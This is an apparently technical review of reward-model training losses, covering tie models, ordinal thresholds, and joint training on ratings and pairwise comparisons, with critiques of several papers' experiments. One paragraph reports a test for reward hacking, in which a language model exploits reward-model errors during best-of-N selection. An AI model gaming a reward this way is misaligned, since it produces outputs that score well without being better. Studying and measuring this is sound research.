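A developer can also keep the Bradley–Terry model and give each tie a soft label of 0.5. Because the loss is linear in the label, the expected loss is the same as when ties are broken by coin flip. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the gap of 1 still shrinks to 0.77, but the labels are less noisy.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds a general theory on this idea. Every grade becomes a label between 0 and 1, and the theory assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. Suppose that share is 80%. With only wins and losses, the label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If ties are available, a rater could give 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06.

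Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels of this kind never increase the Rademacher complexity. This measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise, and it limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The result depends on the assumption about averages, and people may not use "slightly better" in this way. The paper therefore suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. Annotators would then have to estimate other people's opinions instead of judging quality themselves, which may be harder.

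Their experiments used a strong reward model to simulate the labels, so the assumption held by construction. They trained two small models five times on each kind of label:

| Labels | RewardBench, Llama-3.2-1B | RewardBench, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with ties) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

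Most of the gain came from adding the tie option. On held-out pairs from the training source, the differences were under one percentage point. The model that simulated the labels also led RewardBench at the time. A reward model can learn more of what that model knew from finer labels, so equally fine grades from humans might help less.

A second experiment kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and replaced some or all of the wins with ties. RewardBench accuracy showed no clear trend up to 75% ties and stayed between 75.5% and 77.5% for Llama and between 82.4% and 84.9% for Gemma. With only ties, it fell to 44% for Llama and 49% for Gemma, because a model can fit ties perfectly by giving every answer the same reward. *RENEW* (2026), which trains networks to predict what happens next in simulated puzzles, also found only small and inconsistent differences between dropping exact ties and labelling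 them 0.5.

Liu, Pan and colleagues consider the Rao–Kupper model unnecessary for reward models. They argue that a football forecaster needs the probability of a draw, but a reward model only has to capture the general direction of preferences. They also argue that each extra grade would add another parameter to tune. The first argument is reasonable if only the order matters. The second is weaker, because a model can learn these parameters during training, as the ordinal models below do.

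### What training on ties changes

Chen and colleagues added both tie models to DPO. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. For summaries, they used an earlier DPO model to find the closest pairs.

Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scored answer as the winner, made the results worse. With ties added, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions matched the best quality of ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the starting model. They stayed closer because training on a tie pushes the reward gap between the two answers toward zero, and in DPO a gap of zero means that the trained model keeps the starting model's ratio between the answers' probabilities.

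Training on ties also helped the models recognise new ties. On held-out translations, half of them ties, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs separated ties from wins with 60.1% accuracy and identified only 33.1% of the ties. The Rao–Kupper version reached 73.1% overall and 71.7% on ties. Without ties in training, the model usually gave one of two nearly equal translations a probability close to 100% of being preferred.

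Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models to look for ties in more than 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553, so the threshold for a tie depends on the rater. DPO with Rao–Kupper had its largest advantage over plain DPO when the training data contained only ties. That test favored the tie model, because plain DPO was learning from winners that were close to arbitrary, while the tie model's training encouraged it to stay near its starting point.

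They also propose correcting the shrinkage in existing forced-choice data. At its best setting, the correction raised a tiny model's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4%. But the printed algorithm appears to increase the shrinkage. It feeds the enlarged gap into the Bradley–Terry loss, so the network needs an even smaller gap to match the votes. For a true gap of 1 and $\nu=3$, the network would learn 0.58, compared with 0.77 without the correction. Unless the code differs from the printed algorithm, something other than reduced shrinkage caused the improvement.

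Tie models are still used for video. *Reward Lightning* (2026) adopts one because plain Bradley–Terry often gave tied videos sizeable reward gaps. It sets the tie parameter to 5 by hand. If this parameter is Rao–Kupper's $\nu$, the model gives two equally good videos a two-thirds probability of a tie.

### Testing for equal answers

Most benchmarks contain only pairs with a winner. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added a category of 102 prompts that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score combines two tests. Every correct answer must get a higher reward than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Rewards of 5 for red, 4.5 for green and 1 for brown pass both tests. Rewards of 9, 2 and 1 pass only the first, because the gap between red and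 green is 7 and the gap between green and brown is only 1.

Neither test depends on the prompt constant or the scale of the rewards.

Reward models trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss can do well here without any tie labels. Malik and colleagues trained several on the same data. One built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 76.4, and one built on the 70-billion-parameter version scored 88.3. Versions built on Tulu 3, a related family, scored 60.6 and 83.1. A larger network seems to help a lot, but these results don't show whether tie labels would help more.

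Language models that rate answers from 1 to 10 have the opposite weakness and often give several answers the same rating. Judges that must pick one winner don't fit the category at all, so *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves it out.

### Several thresholds

Graded comparisons need one threshold for each change of grade. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use the ordered logit, a standard model for ordered categories. As in Rao–Kupper, the rater perceives the gap plus logistic noise, then picks the grade whose interval contains it. With thresholds $\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\zeta_3$ on A's side and their mirror images on B's,

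$$P(\text{A slightly better})=\sigma(g-\zeta_1)-\sigma(g-\zeta_2),$$
$$P(\text{A better})=\sigma(g-\zeta_2)-\sigma(g-\zeta_3),$$
$$P(\text{A much better})=\sigma(g-\zeta_3).$$

A perceived gap between $-\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_1$ is a tie, with the same probability as in Rao–Kupper. Thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 would give these results:

| Grade | True gap of 1 | True gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 11.9% | 50.0% |
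| A better | 25.8% | 31.8% |
| A slightly better | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| Equal | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| B better, by any amount | 18.2% | 2.9% |

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the grade that the rater chose. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the network.

Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss, which treats each of the six thresholds as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the six logistic penalties. If A is "better", the gap should be above five of the thresholds and below the sixth. The printed formula mistakenly gives "slightly better" in A's favour the same interval as a tie, so code written from it needs a correction.

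### A margin is a threshold without an upper limit

Afsharrad and colleagues criticise margins for having no model of how people grade. In fact the margin loss has half of one. Like the offset loss in DPO, it is minus the log probability that the perceived gap exceeds $m$, with no upper limit. For "slightly better", the margin loss and the ordered logit loss are

$$-\log\sigma(g-\zeta_1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\log\big[\sigma(g-\zeta_1)-\sigma(g-\zeta_2)\big].$$

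The margin here is $m=\zeta_1$, and the second term in the ordered logit sets the upper limit. "Much better" is the highest grade, so the losses are identical if the threshold equals the margin. Chen and colleagues note the same link for DPO, where a fixed offset gives exactly Rao–Kupper's term for wins but no term for ties.

Suppose the thresholds are 1, 2 and 3, and the model predicts a gap of 6 for a pair in which a rater called one response "slightly better". The margin loss still widens the gap, but with a gradient of only 0.007 in magnitude. The ordered logit narrows it, with a gradient of magnitude 0.98.

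The missing term also explains why developers set margins by hand. If $m$ were learned, training would keep lowering it, because a lower margin always reduces the loss. In the ordered logit, lowering the threshold for "better" makes every "slightly better" label less probable, which stops training from lowering the threshold indefinitely.

### Why the thresholds need a penalty

If a pair labelled "slightly better" has a reward gap of 1, and the thresholds for that label are 0.5 and 1.5, the label has a probability of 24.5%. Multiplying all rewards and thresholds by ten raises the probability to 98.7%, although the model still ranks and grades every pair as before. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a network puts the reward gap of every training pair in the correct interval, a larger multiplier always lowers the loss, so there is no finite best fit.

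Contradictory labels would normally stop this growth, since the loss on a wrongly graded pair rises with the multiplier. But a large network can memorise a small dataset, and in a run without a penalty the thresholds did keep growing. Adding $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss keeps the thresholds small, and the rewards then have to stay small too to keep the gaps in the right intervals.

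### What symmetry assumes

The symmetric version uses the same threshold for "A much better" as for "B much better", so a seven-grade form needs three thresholds instead of six. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if people grade a gap the same way in both directions. They suggest that psychological effects such as loss aversion could break the symmetry. But A and B are usually just the first and second answers on the screen, so position bias is a more likely cause. A constant advantage for the second answer would move all six thresholds by the same amount, which one extra parameter could represent, whereas the asymmetric version adds three.

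### How two ratings limit the same gap

Absolute ratings fit into this picture as well. Suppose a rater's thresholds on a 1-to-5 form are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, in units of quality. A rating of 4 then means that the rater's impression was between 3.5 and 4.5. Two ratings together limit the gap:

| Ratings of A and B | Perceived gap |
|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | Between −1 and 1 |
| 4 and 3 | Between 0 and 2 |
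| 4 and 2 | Between 1 and 3 |
| 5 and 1 | More than 3 |

Suppose a rater gives both answers a 3 and also calls A "slightly better", and the comparison thresholds are 0.5 and 1.5. If the rater's impressions did not change, the gap between the answers must be between 0.5 and 1. The comparison sets the lower limit, and the equal ratings set the upper one. The rater's severity cancels out of these limits, as it does in a comparison.

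*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* divides each answer's score into steps, rather than the gap between two answers' scores. The network gives a probability for each possible rating of an answer, and the chance that A wins is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. If A is equally likely to get 4 or 3, and B is equally likely to get 3 or 2, A wins 75% of the time and the ratings tie 25% of the time.

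Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" can restrict each score to part of the scale. Two bad answers both stay in the low region, but the better one can still score higher, so "both bad" need not count as a tie. Adding these labels raised the average on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on network size, and lowered RewardBench scores by 0.2 to 2.4. The labels therefore did little for ranking, and any benefit would have to come from making the absolute level of the scores more meaningful.

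### How well the ordinal losses work

Afsharrad and colleagues compared six losses in 12 settings, which combined three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two datasets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) and two benchmarks (RewardBench and RM-Bench). The table shows their results averaged over models and datasets.

| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Settings with the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
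| Ordered logit, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| All-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |

The symmetric version looks best, but its lead over the strongest alternative is only 1.0 points on RM-Bench and 1.7 on RewardBench, and each result comes from one training run. The asymmetric version did worse than the hand-set margins, so learning thresholds from data isn't an advantage by itself. The comparison also leaves out the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

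An ordinal model can also predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric version chose the exact grade, out of seven, 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Always answering "equal" would be exactly right 21% of the time, because 96 of the pairs had an average grade of zero. The model has therefore learned something, but not much, about strength of preference. The paper's headline figure of about 85% within one grade is for HelpSteer3 validation data.

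Afsharrad and colleagues then fitted thresholds to reward models they had already trained with other losses. The best of these predicted the exact grade only 16.1% of the time. They conclude that a network must learn thresholds and rewards together. But always answering "equal" would have scored higher, so the thresholds were probably badly fitted. They were chosen on the same pairs used to train the reward models, where the reward gaps are likely to be wider than on new pairs, and without a multiplier to rescale the rewards. Fitting both the thresholds and a multiplier on new pairs would be a fairer test.

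### Whether the errors are really smaller

When the symmetric model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse answer higher by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. Afsharrad and colleagues present this 87% reduction as a sign that the ordinal model makes less severe mistakes.

The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the penalty on the thresholds also keeps the rewards small, and the Bradley–Terry model had no such penalty. Dividing all of a model's rewards by eight would reduce its average error by 87% without correcting any rankings. For this reason, Malik and colleagues convert rewards to ranks before comparing them between reward models.

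Scale matters if someone reads the gaps as probabilities. A gap of 3.83 in favor of the worse answer means 98% confidence in that answer, while a gap of 0.50 means 62%. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often things happen. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that the calibration of reward models correlates strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy, so it is worth measuring separately. A fair comparison would fit one multiplier per model on held-out pairs before comparing the errors. The scale can be adjusted anyway when training a language model, since halving both the rewards and the KL penalty $\beta$ leaves the best policy unchanged.

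The number of errors, which doesn't depend on scale, also fell, from 433 to 282. But 282 errors in RewardBench's 2,985 tasks would mean about 91% accuracy, and only the chat category scored that high in the main results for the same setup, so the error analysis probably used a different training run.

### Noisy grades

Afsharrad and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels, moving a share of them by one grade in one test and replacing labels with random ones in the other. The table shows the symmetric model's RewardBench average, which was 84.3% with clean labels.

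| Share of labels changed | Moved by one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

The first kind of damage moved each label up or down with equal probability, so it was random, but they call it a systematic shift and conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic bias. The shift did so little harm because it could turn "slightly better" into a tie or into "better" but could never reverse a preference.

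Shifting every grade one step in A's favour would be a harder test. "B slightly better" would become a tie, and every tie would become a win for A. Asymmetric thresholds could adjust to that, but the symmetric thresholds in this experiment could not. If all raters exaggerated every preference by one grade, whichever answer they preferred, symmetric thresholds could compensate by moving inward.

The first column also shows roughly how much results vary by chance. Changing every label gave a score 3.8 points higher than changing three-quarters of them, and the extra noise is unlikely to have improved the model. This gap between single runs is larger than the symmetric model's average lead over the margin and scaled losses.

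## Training one network on both kinds of label

The reward model can score answers that nobody has labelled if the network's output $r(x,y)$ replaces each item's quality $q_i$ in the joint likelihood. Training then adjusts the network's weights, instead of a list of scores, to maximize the likelihood of the ratings and comparisons together.

### The combined loss

With logistic noise, each comparison contributes the Bradley–Terry loss. For ratings, assume that a score $s$ is a straight-line function of the reward plus normally distributed noise:

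$$s=k\,r(x,y)+h+\varepsilon.$$

The slope $k$ is the number of rating points per unit of reward, the shift $h$ lines up the two zeros, and the noise has variance $V$. The probability density of the rating is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-k\,r-h)^2}{2V}\right).$$

Taking minus the logarithm, dropping the constant and adding the comparisons gives the combined loss:

$$L=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}})+\sum_{\text{ratings}}\left[\frac{(s-k\,r-h)^2}{2V}+\tfrac12\log V\right].$$

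The squared error has a weight of $1/(2V)$, so noisy ratings count for less. A developer doesn't have to guess this weight, because the best-fitting $V$ is the average squared error of the predicted ratings. The $\log V$ term stops training from raising $V$ without limit, which would remove the ratings' influence. The line here maps reward to rating, while the image-quality model maps rating to reward, so the density doesn't need the factor $|a|$.

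The two earlier answers about the South African president have rewards of 2 and 1 and ratings of 4 and 2. If $k=0.8$, $h=1.6$ and $V=0.64$ (a standard deviation of 0.8 points), the predicted ratings are 3.2 and 2.4.

| | Loss | Push on A's reward | Push on B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison (A preferred) | 0.313 | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| Rating of A | 0.500 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Rating of B | 0.125 | 0 | −0.50 |

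The table leaves out the $\log V$ term, which doesn't depend on the rewards. The ratings push harder than the comparison here. If their standard deviation were 1.6 points instead, their pushes would be a quarter as large, at 0.25 and 0.125.

The gradient from a comparison never exceeds 1 in magnitude, but the gradient from a rating grows with the gap between the rating and the model's prediction. At a gap of 3 points it is 3.75, so one rating entered by mistake can outweigh several comparisons. Using ordinal thresholds, or a loss that grows linearly once the error is large, avoids most of this problem.

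### What goes wrong without the slope and shift

The simplest combined loss is the sum of the regression loss and the Bradley–Terry loss. This fixes the slope at 1, which assumes that when one answer is rated one point higher than another, people prefer it 73% of the time.

Suppose people actually choose the better answer 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 3. For each pair, the data contain one comparison and one rating of each answer, with $V=0.64$. A gap of 3 fits the comparisons best and a gap of 1 fits the ratings best, so the combined loss is smallest at a gap of about 1.23. The model would then predict 77% instead of 95%. A learned slope of one third removes the conflict, because a reward gap of 3 then predicts a rating gap of 1.

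Leaving out the shift is less harmful. The network can raise all its outputs to the level of the ratings without changing its predictions for comparisons. The main drawback is large errors early in training, since a new network with outputs near 0 will be off by about 3 points on average. The shift becomes necessary when the data include more than one rating scale. If one dataset uses 0 to 4 and another uses 1 to 5, each needs its own slope and shift. Otherwise, the network can fit both only if its outputs depend on which dataset an answer came from.

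Learning the slope can let rewards grow without limit, the same problem that affects ordinal thresholds. Doubling every reward and halving the slope leaves the predicted ratings unchanged, but it lowers the comparison loss if the network already ranks every training pair correctly. To prevent this, a developer can fit the slope on held-out labels or penalise very small slopes.

In an equivalent version, the network predicts the rating itself, and the comparison loss divides the difference between the two predicted ratings by the slope $k$, as $\sigma\big((r_A-r_B)/k\big)$. This output is easier to read because a 4 means the same as a 4 on the rating form, which is convenient for setting a cut-off.

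### A training loop

Like the joint likelihood, the combined loss works with whatever labels each answer has.

1. Start from a language model with a single-number output layer. Set $h$ to the average rating, $V$ to the variance of the ratings, and $k$ to 1.
2. Draw a batch that mixes comparisons and ratings in proportion to their numbers in the data.
3. Run each answer through the network once to get its reward, even if it has several labels.
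4. Calculate the Bradley–Terry loss for every comparison and the weighted squared error for every rating.
5. Add them up and divide by the total number of labels in the batch.
6. Update the network, $h$ and $V$ by gradient descent. Every few hundred steps, refit $k$ on held-out labels.
7. Check held-out comparisons and held-out ratings separately, and stop when either begins to get worse.

If step 5 averages the comparisons and the ratings separately and then adds the two averages, the smaller dataset gets more weight per label. With 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 ratings, each rating would count twice as much, relative to a comparison, as the likelihood implies.

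Step 7 is there because the network may overfit the ratings and the comparisons at different speeds. On the HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues trained for two passes through the ratings, but more than one pass through the comparisons made their models clearly worse.

The training loop spreads information between prompts in a way the joint model for fixed items can't. The same weights score every prompt, so ratings on some prompts can help set the prompt constants of answers that nobody rated. How well this works depends on how well the network generalises.

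### Separate heads on a shared network

Another way to handle the two units is to give each kind of label its own output layer, or head, on top of the same network. ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model, is an early example. According to *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), ArmoRM first learned from about 585,000 samples to predict ratings of several aspects of an answer. A small gating network, trained on about a million samples, then learned how much weight to give each aspect.

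Zhang and colleagues train both parts at once. Their model has one head for comparisons and another that predicts ratings for aspects such as helpfulness and verbosity, and the loss is

$$-\text{average}\,\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}})+\text{average}\,\lVert \hat{s}-s\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat s$ is the list of predicted ratings and $s$ the list of actual ones. This is close to the combined loss, but it has no $V$. With 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 rated answers, the equal weighting amounts to assuming that ratings have a standard deviation of half a point.

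The loss doesn't need a slope or shift either, because the rating head has its own weights. But nothing ties the two heads to one scale of quality. Ratings influence the comparison head only through the shared network, so they don't determine its prompt constants. A developer who needs a cut-off has to use the rating head.

The two heads did better together than either did alone. The table shows RewardBench scores.

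| Network and data | Comparisons alone | Comparison head, both | Ratings alone | Rating head, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

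The gains are large, but the joint model had more training data because it used both datasets, while each baseline used only one. Training on more comparisons alone might have helped as much. Zhang and colleagues also took the comparison-only scores from an earlier paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

The rating head also improved on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can spot subtle errors when answers vary in style. For the Mistral model trained on the smaller dataset, the score rose from 52.0 to 64.4.

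In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on both HelpSteer2's ratings and pairs converted from those ratings. The rating head scored 56.8 on RewardBench, compared with 51.3 when the network was trained on ratings alone. With UltraFeedback, the scores were 56.3 and 50.0. The converted pairs contain no new judgements, so the gains suggest that the Bradley–Terry loss itself can help a network learn to rank. But random guessing scores 50, so the baselines had learned almost nothing, and the result may not apply to a network that has already learned the ratings well.

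Zhang and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, in which a language model gets high rewards by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. They used each reward model to pick the best of up to 405 answers, then scored the picks with a larger reward model. With Gemma 2B and training data from the same source as the test prompts, the comparison-only model's picks got worse as the number of answers grew, while the joint model's picks kept improving. The larger model was also trained on comparisons from that source, so it may share some of their biases.

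Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked less well. With prompts from a different source, selecting by the average score gave worse answers than using the comparison-trained model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the rating-trained model. A difference in scale between the two sets of scores could also be a cause, because a plain average gives more influence to the model whose scores are more spread out.

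Two theorems have been offered in support of joint training. Under the first, a high score from the comparison head guarantees a minimum score from the rating head, less an error term. That term can exceed the whole range of scores, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. Under the second, joint training reduces the error of both heads when there is a lot of data. This result assumes that a single true set of network weights underlies both kinds of label, which would be false if people use different criteria for rating and comparing.

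### Ratings first, then comparisons

A developer can train the network on ratings first and then on comparisons, which requires no combined loss. Wang and colleagues tested this sequential training on the HelpSteer2 data with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings alone | 93.0 |
| Comparisons alone, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with the plain loss | 92.7 |
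| Ratings, then comparisons with the margin loss | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with the scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then pairs converted from the same ratings, scaled loss | 92.9 |
| Comparisons with the scaled loss, then ratings | 92.2 |

Training on both kinds of label beat training on the better kind alone by 0.7 points with the scaled loss, but the second stage added nothing with the plain and margin losses. "Ratings alone" here means helpfulness ratings. A model trained on all five of HelpSteer2's aspects scored 92.4, even though Wang and colleagues chose the aspects' weights by searching for the best RewardBench score.

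A gain of 0.7 is about one standard error if the two models' errors are independent, and Wang and colleagues selected the scores using RewardBench itself, so the result is only suggestive.

The second stage improves the ranking but loses the 0-to-4 scale. The combined loss uses the ratings until the end of training, so it should preserve the scale better. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model that way, so we can't tell from their data whether such a model would rank as well.

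### What the converted pairs rule out

The model trained on converted pairs also had a second stage, with the same loss and hyperparameter search. It scored 92.9, slightly below the model trained on ratings alone. So unless the gain to 93.7 is due to chance, it must come from some difference between the real comparisons and the converted ones, not just from longer training or the switch to a pairwise loss.

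Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons contain complementary information. That is one possibility, but the experiment leaves at least two others open.

One possible explanation is that any second judgement would have helped. The comparisons gave the model new human labels on answers it had already seen, and averaging two noisy labels is better than having one. A second round of ratings might have done the same. Testing this would require collecting new ratings of the same answers and training on those in the second stage.

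The other is filtering, which differed between the real comparisons and the converted pairs. When Wang and colleagues put the widely disputed comparisons back, the two-stage model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, below that of the model trained on ratings alone. Using all the annotations, instead of the three most similar for each pair, lowered it further to 92.3. A cleaner control would convert the ratings only for pairs that passed the comparison filter.

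The control gave the opposite result to Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where converted pairs helped. The two results are compatible because a 70-billion-parameter network that scores 93.0 after training on ratings has probably learned most of what it can about order from those ratings, while a 3-billion-parameter network that scores near 50 has not.

### The reverse order

Training on comparisons and then on ratings gave 92.2, worse than training on ratings alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the comparison-trained model's outputs were on the wrong scale, since such a model's rewards can run from about −35 to 5, while the ratings run from 0 to 4. An answer with a reward of −15 and a rating of 2 would start with a squared error of 289, and the resulting large updates could damage what the network had learned.

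This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The range they cite is also for a different model, the one they trained on ratings, then on comparisons, and then extrapolated. They give no range for the model that began the reverse sequence.

A simple test of this explanation would be to fit a straight line from the model's rewards to the ratings before the second stage, and build its slope and shift into the output layer. The outputs would then start on the right scale. If the reverse order still did worse, the explanation would be wrong.

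There are other possible explanations for the 0.8-point difference. Later training tends to overwrite earlier training, so the result of each sequence may mainly reflect its last stage, and the comparisons would then have little influence on the final model. The difference could also be partly due to chance.

### Training language models with the result

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct using their best reward model, the two-stage model whose RewardBench score weight extrapolation had raised to 94.1. They used the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and REINFORCE, and also ran PPO with an older reward model trained only on HelpSteer2's ratings.

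| Training of the language model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| PPO, older ratings-only reward model | 38.2% | 49.3% |
| PPO, best reward model | 43.8% | 58.6% |
| REINFORCE, best reward model | 57.6% | 85.0% |

The chatbot trained with the best reward model beat the one trained with the older reward model by 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 9.3 on Arena-Hard. But the older reward model started from Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1 and scored only 88.8 on RewardBench, so the pairwise comparisons may explain little of the improvement. Wang and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the ratings-only reward model, which scored 93.0 and would have been the right control.

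The choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of reward model. With the same reward model, REINFORCE beat PPO by 26 points on Arena-Hard. Its answers were also longer, averaging about 2,200 characters against 1,840, although AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts for length.

Nvidia did not keep the two-stage recipe in its next release. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained with the scaled loss directly from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

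### A probability for every score

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that assigns a probability to each possible score. Absolute ratings and pairwise comparisons can both be used to train these probabilities.

The method prompts a language model to score one answer from 1 to 9, explaining that 1–3 means bad, 4–6 normal and 7–9 good. It takes the probabilities the model gives to the digits 1 to 9 as its next word and rescales them to add up to 1. The final reward is the average score weighted by these probabilities, so the method doesn't need a new output layer.

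For a comparison that A won, the loss is minus the logarithm of

$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_{s_A>s_B}p_A(s_A)\,p_B(s_B).$$

Quality levels restrict this sum. If labels mark both answers as bad, only scores from 1 to 3 count. Here are two ways the network might score such a pair, with each answer split evenly between two scores:

| Scores of A | Scores of B | Loss from the comparison | Loss when both answers are labelled "bad" |
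|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 8 or 9 | 7 or 8 | 0.29 | Infinite |

The comparison alone can't distinguish the rows, for the same reason that it can't determine a prompt constant. The quality levels rule out the second row because they act as a coarse absolute rating. Pairs without quality levels can still contribute the ordinary comparison loss.

When the two answers have different levels, such as good and bad, the restricted sum gives no incentive to score the good answer 9 rather than 7, because every score from 7 to 9 beats every score from 1 to 3 for the bad answer. The method therefore widens the set of allowed score combinations into a triangle, which restores the incentive to separate the two answers. The authors call this "region flooding", and it lets the levels strongly influence the scores without strictly limiting them. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.0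 to 2.9 points on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers.

The main experiments used 130,000 pairs. GPT-4o provided most of the quality levels, and the authors corrected them by hand where an answer in mathematics or coding was demonstrably wrong. For the 32-billion-parameter model, one can compare both kinds of label with each kind alone:

| Labels | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
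|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality levels alone | 85.4 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| Comparisons alone | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| Both | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |

On average, training on both kinds of label was no better than training on comparisons alone. But it raised scores on PPE Correctness by 1.1 to 2.1 points across four network sizes. One would expect a benefit there, because the hand corrections made the levels most reliable for tasks with right and wrong answers.

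A second experiment used better labels. Six human experts assigned quality levels to 31,000 examples of role-playing dialogue. The researchers kept a level only if at least two experts agreed on it, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these data plus an equal amount of general data without levels. The test had 500 questions with 5 to 10 answers each.

| Method | Correct order in a pair | Top-scored answer is good | Bottom-scored answer is bad |
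|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 73.8% | 51.2% | 86.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by difference in level | 75.3% | 53.4% | 87.2% |
| Nine-score model, comparisons alone | 74.4% | 54.1% | 87.8% |
| Nine-score model, comparisons and levels | 75.8% | 55.8% | 89.9% |

Adding the levels improved every measure by 1.4 to 2.1 points. With 500 questions, the standard error of the middle column is about 2 points, so no single difference is convincing, but the improvements all go the same way. Training on the role-playing data alone also produced improvements, though somewhat smaller ones. Human levels therefore seem to help more than GPT-4o's did. But the last two columns measure exactly what the levels teach, so this test favours a model trained on the levels.

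The levels had a clearer effect on what the scores mean. Experts picked 100 clearly good answers and 100 clearly bad ones. The model trained only on comparisons already tended to score the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below, presumably because its prompt explains the scale. Training with the levels moved most of the good ones to between 7 and 9 and most of the bad ones to between 1 and 3. The boundaries between levels mattered little for ranking, since using a 0–9 scale with unequal regions changed the average over the four benchmarks by only 0.1 points.

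### Judges that write before they score

A generative judge is a language model that writes out an assessment and then gives a score. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains such a judge to score single answers from 0 to 10, using comparisons instead of human ratings.

For each pair, the judge assesses each answer several times. A judgement of the preferred answer earns a reward if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and a judgement of the rejected answer earns one if its score is below the preferred answer's average. The reward is 1.2 if the margin is at most 2 points and 1.4 if it is larger. Suppose the judge gives these scores:

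| | Scores | Average | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 8, 8, 7, 5 | 7 | 1.4, 1.4, 1.2, 0 |
| Rejected answer | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 5.5 | 0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.4 |

Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded judgements more likely. If all eight scores were 2 points lower, the rewards would be the same. Like the Bradley–Terry loss, the training signal is therefore unaffected by adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores, even though the judge's output looks like an absolute rating.

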